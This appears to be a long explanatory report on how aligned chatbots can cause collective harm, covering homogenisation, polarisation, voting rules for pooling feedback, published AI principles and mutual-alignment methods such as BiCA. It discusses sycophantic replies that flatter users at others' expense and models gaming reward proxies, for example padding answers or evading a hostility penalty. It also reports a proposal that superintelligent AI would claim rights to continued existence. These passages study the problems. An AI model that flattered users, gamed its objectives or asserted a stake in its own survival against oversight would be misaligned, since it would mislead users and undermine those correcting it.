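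Other experiments found a similar loss of variety. Karouzos and colleagues cite one by Anderson and colleagues (2024), in which people who brainstormed with ChatGPT produced ideas less distinct from other people's. Padmakumar and He (2024) came closer to testing the role of training. They asked people to write argumentative essays either alone, with base GPT-3, or with InstructGPT, which OpenAI had trained on human feedback. Essays became more alike with InstructGPT but not with base GPT-3. Most of the loss of variety came from the text InstructGPT contributed, while the sentences people wrote themselves were no less varied.

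That comparison makes it plausible that post-training can affect human work, but it can't isolate the effect of preference feedback, because InstructGPT had also learned from sample answers. As with Olmo 3, those answers could have caused much of the narrowing. The result also concerns the finished essays more than the writers' own ideas. To show that AI had changed how people think, researchers would need to find the same similarity in work the participants later did without a chatbot.

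Seeing AI ideas can make a group's work more varied. Ashkinaze and colleagues (2025) showed people ideas from ChatGPT, from earlier participants or from both before asking them for their own. High exposure to AI ideas increased the variety of the group's ideas, though it did not make individual ideas more creative. Participants could not ask a chatbot to write for them. Even fairly uniform AI ideas can add variety if they differ from what people would have thought of themselves.

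How people use a chatbot may therefore matter as much as how developers trained it. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* reports earlier work in which prompts explained more of the difference in originality than the choice of model did. In most experiments, everyone has the same task and receives help from the same model, which makes similar work more likely. A student who pastes in an essay question will probably get much the same arguments as classmates who do the same, but one who adds her own notes and asks for objections gives the model different material. Switching to another company's chatbot would probably help the first student less than changing her prompt, since different models often give similar replies to the same question.

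The effect also depends on what people would use instead of chatbots. Classmates who copy from the first page of search results may also produce similar essays. But Karouzos and colleagues cite a study by Wright and colleagues (2026) in which language models produced less varied output than a basic web search. Replacing search with chatbots could therefore still reduce the variety of material people start from.

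## Would combining the feedback of many people solve the problem?

Two studies suggest that developers could prevent some collective harms by asking more people and combining their answers well. Pooled feedback kept Törnberg and colleagues' models close together, and Zhang and colleagues collected comparisons from five countries so that models could learn a wider range of values. Social choice theory, the mathematical study of how to turn many people's preferences into one decision, offers many ways to combine answers, which differ mainly in how they settle disagreements. The choice of method therefore makes no difference to harms that arise from replies every user prefers.

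### What averaging does to disagreement

Standard training already amounts to a voting rule, although developers rarely choose it deliberately. Halpern and colleagues explain that, given unlimited comparisons and a reward model that can score each reply separately, the fitted scores rank replies by the Borda rule. A reply's Borda score is the probability that a random rater prefers it to a random alternative.

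This rule can favour replies that nobody likes much. Shirali and colleagues give an example with three groups of equal size that value summaries of different lengths as follows.

| Group | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| B | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average | 1.33 | 1 | 1.33 |

Medium summaries have the lowest average value. But if the raters' choices follow the Bradley–Terry formula, medium summaries win 50.3% of comparisons with each alternative, so the reward model ranks them first. The formula turns a one-point preference into a 73% chance of choosing the preferred summary and a four-point preference into a 98% chance, so a preference four times as strong moves the chance only about twice as far from 50%.

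The fitted scores may also misdescribe the group's choices, because a single Bradley–Terry model cannot in general reproduce how a mixed population chooses. Suppose half the raters value replies A, B and C at 4, 2 and 0, and the other half are indifferent. A then beats B in 69% of comparisons, and B beats C equally often. A Bradley–Terry model that fits both figures must predict that A beats C 83% of the time, but the true figure is 74%.

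The ranking also depends on which alternatives raters see. Shirali and colleagues analysed a Pew survey that asked 5,101 people how likely they were to consider buying an electric vehicle. The Borda rule ranked first an answer that was only the second or third choice of each political group. A modest change in how often each answer appeared as an alternative put a different answer first. Adding paraphrases of one reply can also change the scores of the others, which matters because language models often produce many versions of the same answer. Halpern and colleagues describe a correction that gives less weight to replies that are similar to others, but someone still has to define when two replies are similar.

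Keeping track of who made each comparison would help. If each rater compares only one pair, an indifferent population looks the same as one divided equally between strong opposing preferences. Under some conditions, two comparisons from each person are enough to tell the two populations apart.

### Other ways to serve many principals

A developer could protect the group that benefits least. *Position: The Complexity of Perfect AI Alignment* (Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues, 2025) describes MaxMin-RLHF, a method that models several groups of users and optimises for the worst-off. If one reply is worth 2 to every user and another is worth 3 to half of them and 1 to the rest, averaging rates the replies equally, but MaxMin-RLHF chooses the first.

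Shirali and colleagues object that we can't tell from raters' choices who is worst off. Suppose one group scores replies A and B at 3 and 2, and another scores them at 0 and 1. A rule that protects the worst-off picks the reply whose lowest score is higher. The lowest scores are 0 for A and 1 for B, so it picks B. Adding 5 to both of the second group's scores leaves that group's choices unchanged, but the lowest scores become 3 for A and 2 for B, so the rule picks A. Of the rules that combine the groups' scores for each reply separately, only weighted sums avoid this problem. A developer who wants to protect the worst-off must therefore decide what counts as zero for each group.

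Separate reward models avoid forcing everyone's preferences into one set of scores. Developers usually group raters by demographic traits or by patterns in their choices, and fit a reward model to each group. They must then decide how to use the models, for example by matching each user to the closest one, showing replies from several, or picking one at random.

Voting rules can also work directly with the share of people who prefer one reply to another, which helps when majorities form a cycle. If three equal groups rank the replies A–B–C, B–C–A and C–A–B, two-thirds prefer A to B, two-thirds prefer B to C, and two-thirds prefer C to A. No single set of scores can reproduce these majorities. In this case, a rule called a maximal lottery picks each reply a third of the time. Nash learning from human feedback applies the same idea to language models by looking for a model whose replies win,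 on average, at least half of comparisons against those of any rival.

Halpern and colleagues report that Nash learning has the best possible guarantee against one kind of welfare loss. Suppose everyone values each reply between 0 and 1 and makes one comparison, and η measures how reliably their choices reflect those values. In the worst case, when η is large, the best reply is worth about η/2 times as much to the population as what Nash learning selects. No method can guarantee a smaller ratio. For standard training without a penalty for drifting from the starting model, the worst-case ratio is at least about η. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) cautions that some of the links between voting theory and model training are at the preprint stage and not yet settled practice.

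### Who gains and who loses from a shared model

Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, offer a way to calculate these losses person by person. They describe replies by features, such as warmth or detail. A list of weights, θ, records how much a person values each feature. A second list, ψ, which they call the model's impact, records how much more of each feature the model delivers than one that chose between replies at random. The person's welfare is

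U = θ · ψ

which means multiplying each weight by the matching impact and adding the results. Suppose a model delivers 0.3 more warmth and 0.1 less detail than random choice. Someone who gives both features a weight of 1 gains 0.2. Someone who gives detail a weight of 5 loses 0.2 and would have been better off with the random model.

Adding a person to the pool of raters can therefore create an externality, because it changes the model that everyone else uses. A developer can limit such harm by setting a minimum level of welfare for each person and maximising total welfare within that constraint. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that this is equivalent to giving extra weight to the people who would otherwise fall below the minimum.

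The researchers tested the approach on the preferences of 2,387 people from the Community Alignment dataset. Maximising total welfare left some people worse off than random choice would have, as did pooled training. Welfare floors prevented this but reduced average welfare, and stricter floors reduced it more. Most of the reduction came from protecting a small number of people. The researchers calculated these gains and losses from preferences fitted to people's choices, using only 15 features, so they did not observe anyone being harmed.

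The framework can include a reply's effect on strangers, as long as people's recorded preferences reflect it. But it adds up welfare one question at a time, so it is poorly suited to capturing homogenisation. It gives the thousandth reply that compares time to a river the same weight as the first, even though the loss of variety comes from the repetition.

### When everyone prefers the harmful reply

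In the example of 1,000 chatbot users, each person gains 2 from an agreeing reply, whatever the others receive, so there is no disagreement for a voting rule to settle. A rule satisfies unanimity if it ranks one reply above another whenever everybody prefers the first. Halpern and colleagues point out that every standard voting rule meets this condition, and that violating it means ignoring the strongest possible sign of agreement.

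Every method described so far would therefore choose the agreeing reply if it worked as intended. Averaging puts that reply two points ahead of the candid one. Every group prefers it by the same margin, so protecting the worst-off group doesn't change the choice. Separate reward models all score it higher, and it wins every vote. A welfare floor would not block it, since each person's recorded welfare goes up. But if everyone receives it, they all end at −0.997.

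Real reward models can violate unanimity, meaning that they can rank a reply lower even though every rater preferred it. Halpern and colleagues describe a proof of this for models that score replies by a weighted sum of fixed features. It can happen because the same weights also have to fit all the other comparisons. This could accidentally block a harmful reply that every rater preferred, but it could just as well block a beneficial one.

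Now suppose the developer asks the same people to choose between a policy of giving everybody agreeing replies and a policy of giving everybody candid ones. The first leaves each user at −0.997 and the second at 0, so all 1,000 choose the candid policy, and any rule that respects unanimity prevents the harm. Neither the number of people nor their values have changed, so what people judge matters as well as how many of them judge it.

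A developer who trains one shared model is choosing a policy, because the training affects the replies that all users receive. With pooled feedback, the developer bases this choice on people's judgements of single replies. Even Nash learning, which formally compares whole policies, does so by comparing one reply from each at a time. It doesn't account for what would happen if everyone received replies from the same policy.

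The example shows that the two questions can have opposite answers, but not that real people would answer them differently. Real users would also disagree about policies. Suppose 300 of the 1,000 gain 4 from agreement instead of 2. They would end at about +1 under the agreeing policy and vote for it, while the other 700 would vote against it. The average result would be about −0.4, so both majority voting and averaging would reject the policy. If those 300 gained 6, the average would be about +0.2 and averaging would accept the policy, although 70% would still oppose it. The choice of voting rule therefore matters again once people judge policies.

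### Would people foresee the harm?

Users can judge a policy well only if they roughly know its effects. Suppose agreeing replies do 0.003 of harm to each other person, but users believe the figure is 0.001. They would expect to end at about +1 and would unanimously approve a policy that leaves them at about −1.

Such mistakes are likely, since even most of the researchers Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed wrongly predicted a chatbot's effect, and InstructGPT's raters could only speculate about potential harm.

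*Position: Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (Kazeev and Phan, 2026) suggests that models should learn what people would prefer if they had accurate information about the consequences. For collective harms, someone would first have to produce that information, and the evidence on whether chatbots increase polarisation is still too weak for a reliable forecast. Whoever wrote the forecast would also have considerable influence over raters' choices.

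### Would people answer honestly?

People may also misreport their preferences to influence a shared system. Suppose a robot sets the temperature of an office to the average of what two people request. One wants 20 degrees and the other wants 24, so honest requests produce 22. If the second person asks for 28, she gets the 24 she wants. The first can then ask for 12 to bring the temperature down to 20, and soon the requests reveal little about what either person wants.

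Fickinger and colleagues study this problem in multi-principal assistance games, in which a robot learns from several people and tries to maximise their total welfare. They show that people can easily manipulate a standard learning method by exaggerating, and that a computer can quickly work out the most effective exaggeration.

They cite Microsoft's chatbot Tay as a real case. Tay learned from messages on Twitter in 2016, and pranksters taught it to make racist comments in less than a day, partly by sending extreme messages and partly by sending so many.

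A theorem by the philosopher Allan Gibbard limits the possible remedies. If people can have any preferences, the only rules under which honesty is always the best strategy are those that let one person choose, those that allow just two outcomes, and lotteries between such rules. One remedy is therefore to pick a person at random for each question and give the reply she would choose. Wojtowicz and colleagues show that pooled training can have the same average impact as this lottery, provided that the training questions match the ones people later ask and the model reproduces the raters' split. Tuning with a low β would instead enlarge the majority's share, as in the earlier examples. The lottery also ignores how strongly people feel, so it can harm a minority who care a great deal to satisfy a majority who hardly care.

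In an earlier paper, Fickinger and colleagues propose discouraging exaggeration by having people take turns operating the robot before it acts for all of them. Anyone who exaggerates during her turn has to live with the result of her own choices. In a vote with three people and three options, the share of situations in which someone could gain by lying fell from one-third to one-ninth when each person received the direct result of her own choice as well as the group's.

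Combining people's feedback works well for judgements about personal benefit but poorly for collective harm. It encourages people to choose what directly benefits them most, which in the chatbot example is the agreeing reply. A vote between two policies is more promising because it falls under Gibbard's exception for rules with two outcomes, where nobody gains by voting against the policy they prefer. Whoever chooses the two policies could still manipulate the result.

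It is less clear how much strategic answers matter today. In one version of their paper, Wojtowicz and colleagues write that misreporting is not yet a major issue for chatbots, but they expect it to become more important as AI systems make more consequential decisions. Sahoo and colleagues go further and argue that no computationally feasible method can both represent a global population closely and resist manipulation. They estimate that true global representation would need 10 million to 100 million samples. That estimate deserves caution, because they define representation by how accurately a developer estimates people's average judgement of a model. For any given model, a random sample of about 10,000 people can estimate that average to within about one percentage point, however large the population.

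### Pooling against personalisation

Pooling people's feedback keeps models from diverging, but it can reduce variety by giving everyone the same compromise. Personalisation preserves differences between users, but Halpern and colleagues warn that it may narrow the information each person sees and reinforce existing views.

Variety and separation are different. Suppose half the public prefers reply A to a political question and half prefers reply B. The table compares three ways of answering the two groups.

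| Approach | Two users from the same group get the same reply | Two users from different groups get the same reply | Users get the reply they prefer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone gets A | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| Each group gets its favourite | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| Everyone gets A or B at random | 50% | 50% | 50% |

Personalised and random replies are equally varied across the whole public, because in both cases two randomly chosen users get the same reply about half the time. But only personalisation gives the two groups different material. With random replies, half of the users get a reply they like less, and some might leave for a rival chatbot that always gives them their favourite. Törnberg and colleagues' simulation suggests that this kind of sorting of users between chatbots could then make the models diverge.

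Showing everyone both replies would avoid much of this conflict. It suits questions about political arguments or competing interpretations, where users benefit from seeing several views. It is less useful for someone who wants one finished story, and an AI agent acting on a user's behalf can usually take only one course of action.

A developer can also personalise some features of a model and use pooled feedback for others. For example, the model can match a user's language or preferred level of detail without changing which political arguments it presents. The trade-off is sharpest for contested questions, where people most want an answer they agree with and where giving them different answers is most likely to divide them. Personalisation does not solve the unanimity problem, because each user's model would still learn that the user prefers replies that agree with them.

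### Are people's preferences the right target?

Kazeev and Phan reject aggregated preferences as an alignment target, however well developers combine them. They argue that widely held preferences often sustain the problems people say they want to escape. About 30% of adults worldwide believe that raising a child properly requires physical punishment. Fewer than half of survey respondents in Iraq and Lebanon said that accepting a bribe at work is never justifiable. A model that faithfully reflected such views could help entrench violence and corruption.

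They propose minimum standards that no preference can override. A model should aim to solve the user's problem while staying factually accurate, honest and lawful. Beyond these standards, they welcome differences. A model should adapt to local languages and customs, and present the range of reasonable views on legitimate trade-offs, such as economic growth against conservation.

Pluralists, who want AI to reflect the diversity of human values, can reply that democratically negotiated norms have a legitimacy that principles chosen by experts lack. They can also object that the floor itself reflects a particular Western tradition. Kazeev and Phan accept that any defence of the floor comes from within some tradition. But they argue that each part of it can be tested by something other than popularity, as accuracy can be checked against the facts. They add that majorities have often endorsed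 discrimination, so a fair procedure does not guarantee a good result.

The two sides are closer than this exchange suggests. Kazeev and Phan acknowledge that leading pluralist proposals already exclude unreasonable or hateful replies, and they want developers to publish their fixed limits and let affected communities challenge them. Someone must still decide what counts as competent or lawful in disputed cases, so writing and interpreting the limits also raises the problem of combining judgements. The two sides still disagree largely about whether developers should start from fixed limits or from people's values, and about who decides which matters each should settle.

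For some collective harms, a floor has a clear advantage over any way of counting preferences. It would rule out the agreeing reply in the 1,000-user example because that reply sacrifices accuracy, without anyone having to forecast the reply's effects on society. Kazeev and Phan's definition of honesty also treats misleading omissions made to win approval as dishonest, which would cover a chatbot that picks only the facts a user wants to hear.

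Homogenisation is harder to address this way. Kazeev and Phan judge competence by the user's own goal, so an effect on other people counts only if it also makes a reply inaccurate, dishonest or unlawful. A chatbot could give 1,000 students the same accurate, useful essay outline without violating the floor.

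## Can a developer write the good of society into the training target?

A developer can choose a training target that includes more than users' preferences. The developer is also a principal, and it can instruct its system to protect strangers and public debate while serving the user. A defender of single-principal methods can argue that this is enough, because a system that faithfully serves a principal who cares about society will take care of society too.

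A developer is also better placed than a user to act on such a concern, because it can change the replies all users receive at once, compare millions of conversations and run experiments on them. The defence therefore depends on what developers ask of their systems and whether they can tell if it works.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI ask of their models

Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* warns that because Claude talks to so many people at once, nudging them towards its own views could affect society far more than one person doing the same. Anthropic therefore wants Claude to help people reason for themselves, and to avoid encouraging excessive dependence on AI or "a homogenization of views". On political questions, Claude should by default give balanced information, use neutral terms and not volunteer its opinions. It should also make the best case for most viewpoints on request.

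Anthropic asks Claude to weigh harm to third parties as well, and to treat harm across society as generally worse than local harm. But Claude has to balance these harms against other considerations. The hard constraints, which no instruction can override, rule out things such as help with mass-casualty weapons or attacks on power grids, but none of them covers polarisation or homogenisation. Businesses that build products on Claude can switch off some defaults, including balanced perspectives on controversial topics, for purposes such as debate practice.

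The October 2025 edition of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) contains similar commitments. OpenAI won't allow people to use its models for manipulation at scale or for "eroding participation in civic processes". Its assistant should not avoid topics in ways that could, if repeated at scale, shut some viewpoints out of public life. It should also be objective by default and not steer users in pursuit of an agenda. OpenAI has since updated the document twice. According to its *Model Release Notes*, the changes mainly concern teenagers, although the August 2026 update also clarifies how to handle false or unsupported premises, which is relevant to sycophancy.

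Anthropic and OpenAI differ on how far a model should pursue the good of society. Anthropic wants Claude to benefit the world through its work for users. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes benefiting humanity as the company's goal, but not one its models should pursue autonomously. A model may consider that goal when a principle is unclear, but may not act on it directly without an explicit instruction.

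Both companies describe checks on their models' behaviour. OpenAI has released Model Spec Evals, a set of test scenarios that covers as many of the document's requirements as possible with a small number of examples. Anthropic promises to report where Claude's behaviour departs from the constitution, for instance in the "system cards" it publishes about its models. These checks don't measure effects on users, so a chatbot could pass every test of political balance while its users became more hostile to one another or handed in more similar essays.

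### Adding a social cost to the objective

Written principles leave the model to judge how much weight a collective harm deserves. A developer could instead put a number on it and maximise

average user value − λ × collective cost − β × KL(tuned model ‖ starting model)

The collective harm term measures something like polarisation across the whole population. The constant λ sets how much user value the developer will give up to reduce that harm by one unit.

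In the example of 1,000 chatbot users, an agreeing reply gives the user a benefit of 2 and does the other 999 a total harm of 2.997. With λ set to 1, the agreeing reply scores −0.997 and a candid reply scores 0, so training would favour candour. But the developer has to know how large the harm is. If it underestimated the harm as badly as the misinformed users in the earlier example did, training would favour the agreeing reply, even if the developer sincerely wanted to protect the public.

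Homogenisation needs a different calculation, because a reply causes it only by being common. Suppose students ask for an essay outline, and the model can offer outline A, worth 1 to a student, or outline B, worth 0.8. If a share p of the students get A, the chance that two of them get the same outline is p² + (1 − p)². With this as the collective cost, and leaving out the KL penalty, the developer maximises

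0.8 + 0.2p − λ[p² + (1 − p)²]

If λ is 0.1 or less, every student gets A. Above 0.1, the best share of students who get A is 0.5 + 0.05/λ. When λ is 0.25, 70% of students get A, the chance of a match falls from 100% to 58%, and the average value of an outline falls from 1 to 0.94.

A developer can estimate homogenisation from its own logs, but polarisation is much harder to estimate. Logs record which replies people received, but not how they came to feel about the other party, so the developer would need to survey people, including those who never use the chatbot. It would also have to separate the effect of the replies from everything else that happened in the meantime. As with social media feeds, this would probably mean comparing whole communities under different policies.

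The weight λ is a judgement about how much of users' satisfaction is worth giving up for a given reduction in hostility, so no experiment can determine it. A developer who leaves out the social term still makes that judgement, by setting λ to zero.

### Ranking feeds to reduce hostility

Researchers have tested a simpler version of the idea on social media that scores each post instead of measuring effects on society. A recommender could rank posts by predicted engagement minus λ times a hostility score. Suppose an insulting post scores 0.9 for engagement and 0.8 for hostility, while a calmer post scores 0.6 and 0.1. If λ is zero, the insulting post ranks first. If λ is 0.5, the insulting post's total is 0.50 and the calmer post's is 0.55, so the calmer post ranks first.

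Piccardi and colleagues ran a ten-day experiment with 1,256 X users during the 2024 US presidential campaign to test whether such a change in ranking affects people. A language model identified the hostile and antidemocratic posts, and the researchers' software moved them up or down the feed without X's help. Compared with control groups, participants who saw less of this material felt warmer towards the other party, and those who saw more felt colder. Each change was slightly more than two points on a 100-point feeling thermometer.

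The two-point change is small, but it took only ten days. The three-month experiments on Facebook and Instagram found no significant effect, but they changed which sources people saw or the order of posts, whereas Piccardi and colleagues targeted hostile content. This may explain the difference, since most posts from like-minded friends don't attack anyone. The experiment supports using hostility as a proxy for harm, at least in the short term. It cannot show whether the effect would last, or whether people posting would learn to express the same contempt in ways the language model doesn't detect.

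### Why a written target leaves gaps

That last problem affects any target a developer writes down. Stanczak, Meade and colleagues (2025), in *Societal Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment*, explain it by comparing alignment to a contract that pairs an action by the agent with a reward function set by the principal. A complete contract would specify the right action and reward for every possible prompt and reply. Nobody can write one, because there are too many situations to foresee and human values are hard to turn into numbers, so the model is trained on a reward that only partly matches what the developer meant. For example, a model trained to be "helpful" may learn to write long answers because they score higher, even if they don't help. Similarly, a rule against "harmful bias" leaves open what counts as harmful or as bias.

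A penalty for social harm has the same gaps. A chatbot penalised for partisan insults could politely give each user only the facts that support their side. In Rathje and colleagues' experiments, the choice of facts seemed to influence opinions more than flattery did, so much of the harm could remain. A penalty on similar embeddings might be no better. In Schaeffer and colleagues' study, rewording the requests spread out the embeddings without significantly increasing the number of ideas, and a model trained to lower its similarity score could learn to do the same.

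Contracts between people are also incomplete. Stanczak and colleagues point out that social norms, economic incentives and law help fill the gaps. People usually know what is appropriate in situations no rule covers, an ability the researchers call normative competence. A chatbot without it might suggest an evening at a bar to someone in a region that prohibits alcohol.

Anthropic generally prefers to give Claude good judgement rather than strict rules because rules can't anticipate every case, but it accepts that judgement is less predictable and harder to evaluate. OpenAI puts more weight on explicit rules, partly because people can debate them. If the only rule were to "be helpful and safe", the model would decide what that meant in each case. Developers face the same trade-off with collective harm. A precise penalty gives outsiders something to check but can be gamed, while a general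 instruction to protect public debate covers more cases but makes failure harder to prove.

Stanczak and colleagues conclude that no single alignment stage, fixed in advance, can be enough. They want a wider range of people to help shape what models do, and see the gaps in the training target as an opportunity for this.

### What a system can see in one conversation

A model asked for an essay outline has no information about how many similar requests were made that day. OpenAI acknowledges that its assistant rarely has full details of a user's situation or information about what will happen to a reply later. Anthropic gives similar reasons for Claude to be cautious about acting on its own judgement, and adds that a mistake may be repeated across many conversations.

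As a partial remedy, Anthropic suggests that Claude imagine 1,000 different users sending the same message and choose the best reply for all of them, so that its replies work more like policies. If these users ask which household chemicals produce a dangerous gas, most are probably curious or want to stay safe, so Claude should answer. If a request could lead to terrible harm, one dangerous user in a million might be enough reason to refuse.

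This exercise covers what different people might do with a reply, but the loss of variety comes from many harmless people doing the same thing with it. Claude would have to ask a further question, such as what happens if all 1,000 students hand in the same outline. It could act on the answer without seeing any other conversation, since each copy of the model in the outline example only has to offer A 70% of the time. Polarisation is harder to address this way because imagining the 1,000 users doesn't reveal how a reply will affect them.

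The developer can look for effects after release instead. In June 2025, OpenAI withdrew a version of its o4-mini model less than a week after deploying it, because automated monitoring had detected an increase in flagged content. The company had only meant to improve the length of the replies. This shows that a developer can notice a pattern across many conversations and reverse a change quickly. However, the flagged content appeared in the conversations themselves, and within days. Hostility between political parties may build up over years, partly among people who have never used the chatbot, and by then the developer will have replaced the model several times.

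### Would competitors drop the social term?

In the example of 1,000 users, anyone who leaves a candid chatbot for an agreeable one gains 2. A developer that protects the public could therefore lose customers to one that doesn't, and the harm would continue on the rival's system.

OpenAI relies on this kind of competition. It gives businesses that build on its models broad latitude, trusting that those with overly restrictive rules for their users will be less competitive. The same pressure would penalise a restriction that benefits strangers but that users dislike. Competition could also weaken the effect of a social term already in the training target, since Anthropic generally wants Claude to go along with businesses that change its defaults on political balance.

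How much a developer would lose is uncertain. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants liked the extra-sycophantic chatbot less than the ordinary one, so a developer could probably limit flattery without losing much. But people spent much less time on Facebook and Instagram without the trained ranking. One company may be able to adopt a small λ alone, but it could probably adopt a large λ only if its rivals did too.

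A common standard would remove the advantage of dropping the term, provided that companies could check one another's compliance. Regulators could enforce such a standard, but they would need evidence that a court would accept. LaCroix describes what economists call non-verifiability, in which the people involved can observe an outcome but a third party such as a court cannot verify it. A law against increasing polarisation would run into this problem, because politicians, news outlets and several AI companies all influence polarisation. A duty to test models for political balance, or to publish how similar their replies are, would be easier to enforce. But those measures are proxies again, and companies could meet the requirements without reducing the harm.

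### Who decides what is good for society?

Even if a developer could measure social harm perfectly, a private company would still be deciding what the public should be protected from. OpenAI gives this as a reason for its own restraint, saying that if it trained models to decide which instructions to obey based on its view of what is good for society, it would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level".

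Better measurement would make this objection stronger. A company that could reliably reduce hostility by adjusting the replies its model gives to hundreds of millions of people would also know a good deal about how to move public opinion in other ways. Well-meant neutrality can have side effects too. If everyone receives the same balanced summary of a dispute, polarisation may fall while people's views of it become more alike.

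Anthropic shares some of this worry. It wants Claude to refuse to help anyone, including Anthropic, concentrate power illegitimately. But Anthropic also writes and revises the constitution, which it treats as the final authority on how Claude should behave. *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, an essay in the *California Law Review*, contrasts the 79-page constitution of January 2026 with the much shorter 2023 version, which drew its principles from sources such as the UN Declaration of Human Rights and Apple's terms of service.

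Developers reply that they publish their principles and invite criticism. Publication lets people distinguish intended behaviour from unintended behaviour. Lawfare adds that the constitution seems more open to public review than system prompts (the background instructions companies give their chatbots), which can change rapidly and which some companies keep private. OpenAI has gone further and asked for public input. It ran pilot studies with around 1,000 people, but conceded that these did not yet reflect broad perspectives. In September 2025, it revised parts of the Model Spec after a public consultation it calls Collective Alignment.

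The company makes the final decisions in these consultations, with advice from the public. Any OpenAI employee can propose changes to the Model Spec, but a group of people from across the company must approve them. LaCroix argues that this makes alignment a problem of governance. Institutions have to decide whether a system is aligned enough, for whom and with what trade-offs, and the communities it affects need a way to contest the decision. He notes that the people most affected by a predictive policing program have the least opportunity to correct it. People harmed by chatbots that others use are in a similar position, because the feedback a developer collects from its users will not include theirs.

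## What is mutual alignment, and has it been shown to work?

Mutual alignment is an umbrella term for proposals in which people and AI both adapt. Researchers also call it bidirectional alignment, co-adaptation or co-alignment. Pooled feedback, written principles and social penalties, by contrast, change the AI system but take people's goals and habits as given. Mutual alignment could matter for collective harms because some of them, including homogenisation, depend partly on how people use chatbots.

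The idea is older than language models. *Mapping Human-Agent Co-Learning and Co-Adaptation* (2025), a review of earlier studies, covers a 2002 proposal for a game in which a user and a lifelike agent learn to read each other's minds, and 2009 work on measuring mutual adaptation between people and rehabilitation robots. Recent proposals extend the idea to alignment in general but differ greatly in what they require of people.

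### From learning about AI to revising human values

Under the mildest proposal, people would become better informed and more critical. *Towards Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (Shen, Knearem and colleagues, 2024) defines bidirectional alignment as two connected processes. (This is a different team from the Shen and colleagues who tested AI organisations.) "Aligning AI to humans" means using what people specify to train, steer and customise AI. "Aligning humans to AI" means studying how people's thinking and behaviour adjust to AI, and helping people understand, criticise, work with and adapt to it. Despite its name, this second process doesn't require anyone to adopt an AI system's values. A user who learns to spot and reject a chatbot's mistakes would count as a success.

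Shen and colleagues divide the field into four research questions:

1. Which human values matter for alignment, and how do people specify them?
2. How can developers build those values into AI?
3. How might people learn to perceive, explain and criticise AI?
4. How do people and society change their behaviour in response to AI?

The review examines how well existing research covers these questions, using 411 publications selected from 34,213 published between January 2019 and January 2024. Much of the work on how people adjust their thinking concerned explanations of an AI system's decisions. Far less of it taught people general skills for using and questioning AI. Most studies of collaboration assumed that the AI system was a less capable assistant. The review doesn't test whether adaptation by both people and AI systems works better than adaptation by only one of them.

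Others have reached similar definitions. McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment*, reviewed 172 articles and concluded that value alignment is an ongoing process between people and autonomous agents and has to balance the conflicting demands of different groups. Chen, Gonzalez and colleagues (2026), in *Align AI to Dynamic Human-AI Workflows*, argue that fixed records of people's preferences don't capture how those preferences depend on context and change during an interaction.

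In *Co-Alignment*, Li and Song (2025) call for a closer kind of adaptation. They object that reinforcement learning from human feedback treats human thinking as fixed, and they compare a good partnership to a chess grandmaster and a chess engine learning from each other's strengths. Their method, Bidirectional Cognitive Alignment (BiCA), trains both partners to change how they act and communicate, within set limits.

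Under the most demanding proposal, humanity would revise its values. Zeng, Zhao and colleagues (2025) argue in *Super Co-alignment of Human and AI for Sustainable Symbiotic Society* that an AI system far more intelligent than people would have no good reason to keep to conventional human values, and would eventually claim rights such as privacy and continued existence. They therefore want people and such systems to design shared values jointly. Under their draft principles, people would respect AI's privacy and adapt their laws, AI would show empathy and ensure safety, and both would aim for mutual trust. They limit this joint design to AI with at least human-level general intelligence, because less capable systems couldn't take part.

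Until then, Zeng and colleagues want developers to combine outside oversight with attempts to give AI self-awareness and empathy. They also want ultimate decisions in that oversight to remain centred on people, which is hard to combine with joint design. If people always prevailed when they and a superintelligent system disagreed about a proposed change, the system would be only an adviser. It is also doubtful that people could prevail over a partner so much more capable. The proposal is a vision with a research plan, and no experiment has tested it as a whole.

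### How BiCA trains two partners

BiCA is specific enough to test. Li and Song's main task, MapTalk, uses an eight-by-eight grid with obstacles. The AI partner has to reach a goal but sees only the three-by-three area around itself. The "human" partner sees the whole map but cannot move the AI, so the two have to communicate.

**Learned messages.** The "human" can send a compass direction, a number from 1 to 4, a landmark or a short command. The AI can send requests and proposals. A network called the protocol generator selects the AI's messages based on the state of the task, the AI's uncertainty, and recent errors and changes in reward. The partners learn when to use each message instead of following a fixed codebook.

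**Translating between representations.** Each partner is a neural network that summarises its situation as a list of numbers. The two networks may produce very different lists for the same situation, much as two maps can give one town different grid references. A third network learns to convert the "human" partner's list into the AI's format, and training rewards a close match.

**An instructor.** Another network can send the "human" extra guidance. Each intervention adds a small cost, so the instructor learns to intervene sparingly.

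The pair shares a reward, losing 1 point per step, 5 per collision and 0.05 per message token, and gaining 50 for reaching the goal. A trip that reaches the goal in 30 steps, with one collision and 40 message tokens, would score 50 − 30 − 5 − 2 = 13.

**A limit on change.** Training adds a penalty if either partner's behaviour moves too far from where it started:

λ_A × max(0, KL_A − τ_A) + λ_H × max(0, KL_H − τ_H)

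As before, KL measures how far behaviour has moved from its starting point. The constant τ is how far a partner may move without penalty, and the subscripts stand for the AI and the human. If τ is 0.5 for both and λ is 2, a partner at 0.4 adds nothing to the penalty, while a partner at 0.7 is 0.2 over the limit and adds 0.4. After each round of training, λ rises for a partner that is over its limit and falls for one that is under it. Standard preference training, by contrast, penalises every departure from the starting model and does not limit how far the person changes.

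The human limit is the most original part of the method, but also the hardest to transfer to real people. In BiCA's training procedure, it corrects the network that plays the human. A developer can't correct a real person this way, and would instead have to restrain the AI whenever its messages seemed to be changing the user too much. That requires an estimate of how the user would have behaved without the AI. Li and Song did not test such a system.

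### What the navigation experiment can show

Li and Song compared BiCA with a baseline meant to represent ordinary one-way alignment, in which only the AI adapts.

| Measure | BiCA | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Trips that reached the goal | 85.5% | 70.3% |
| Average number of steps | 53.8 | 59.7 |
| Mutual adaptation rate | 89.6% | 27.2% |
| Convergence on a shared way of communicating | 84.3% | 19.5% |

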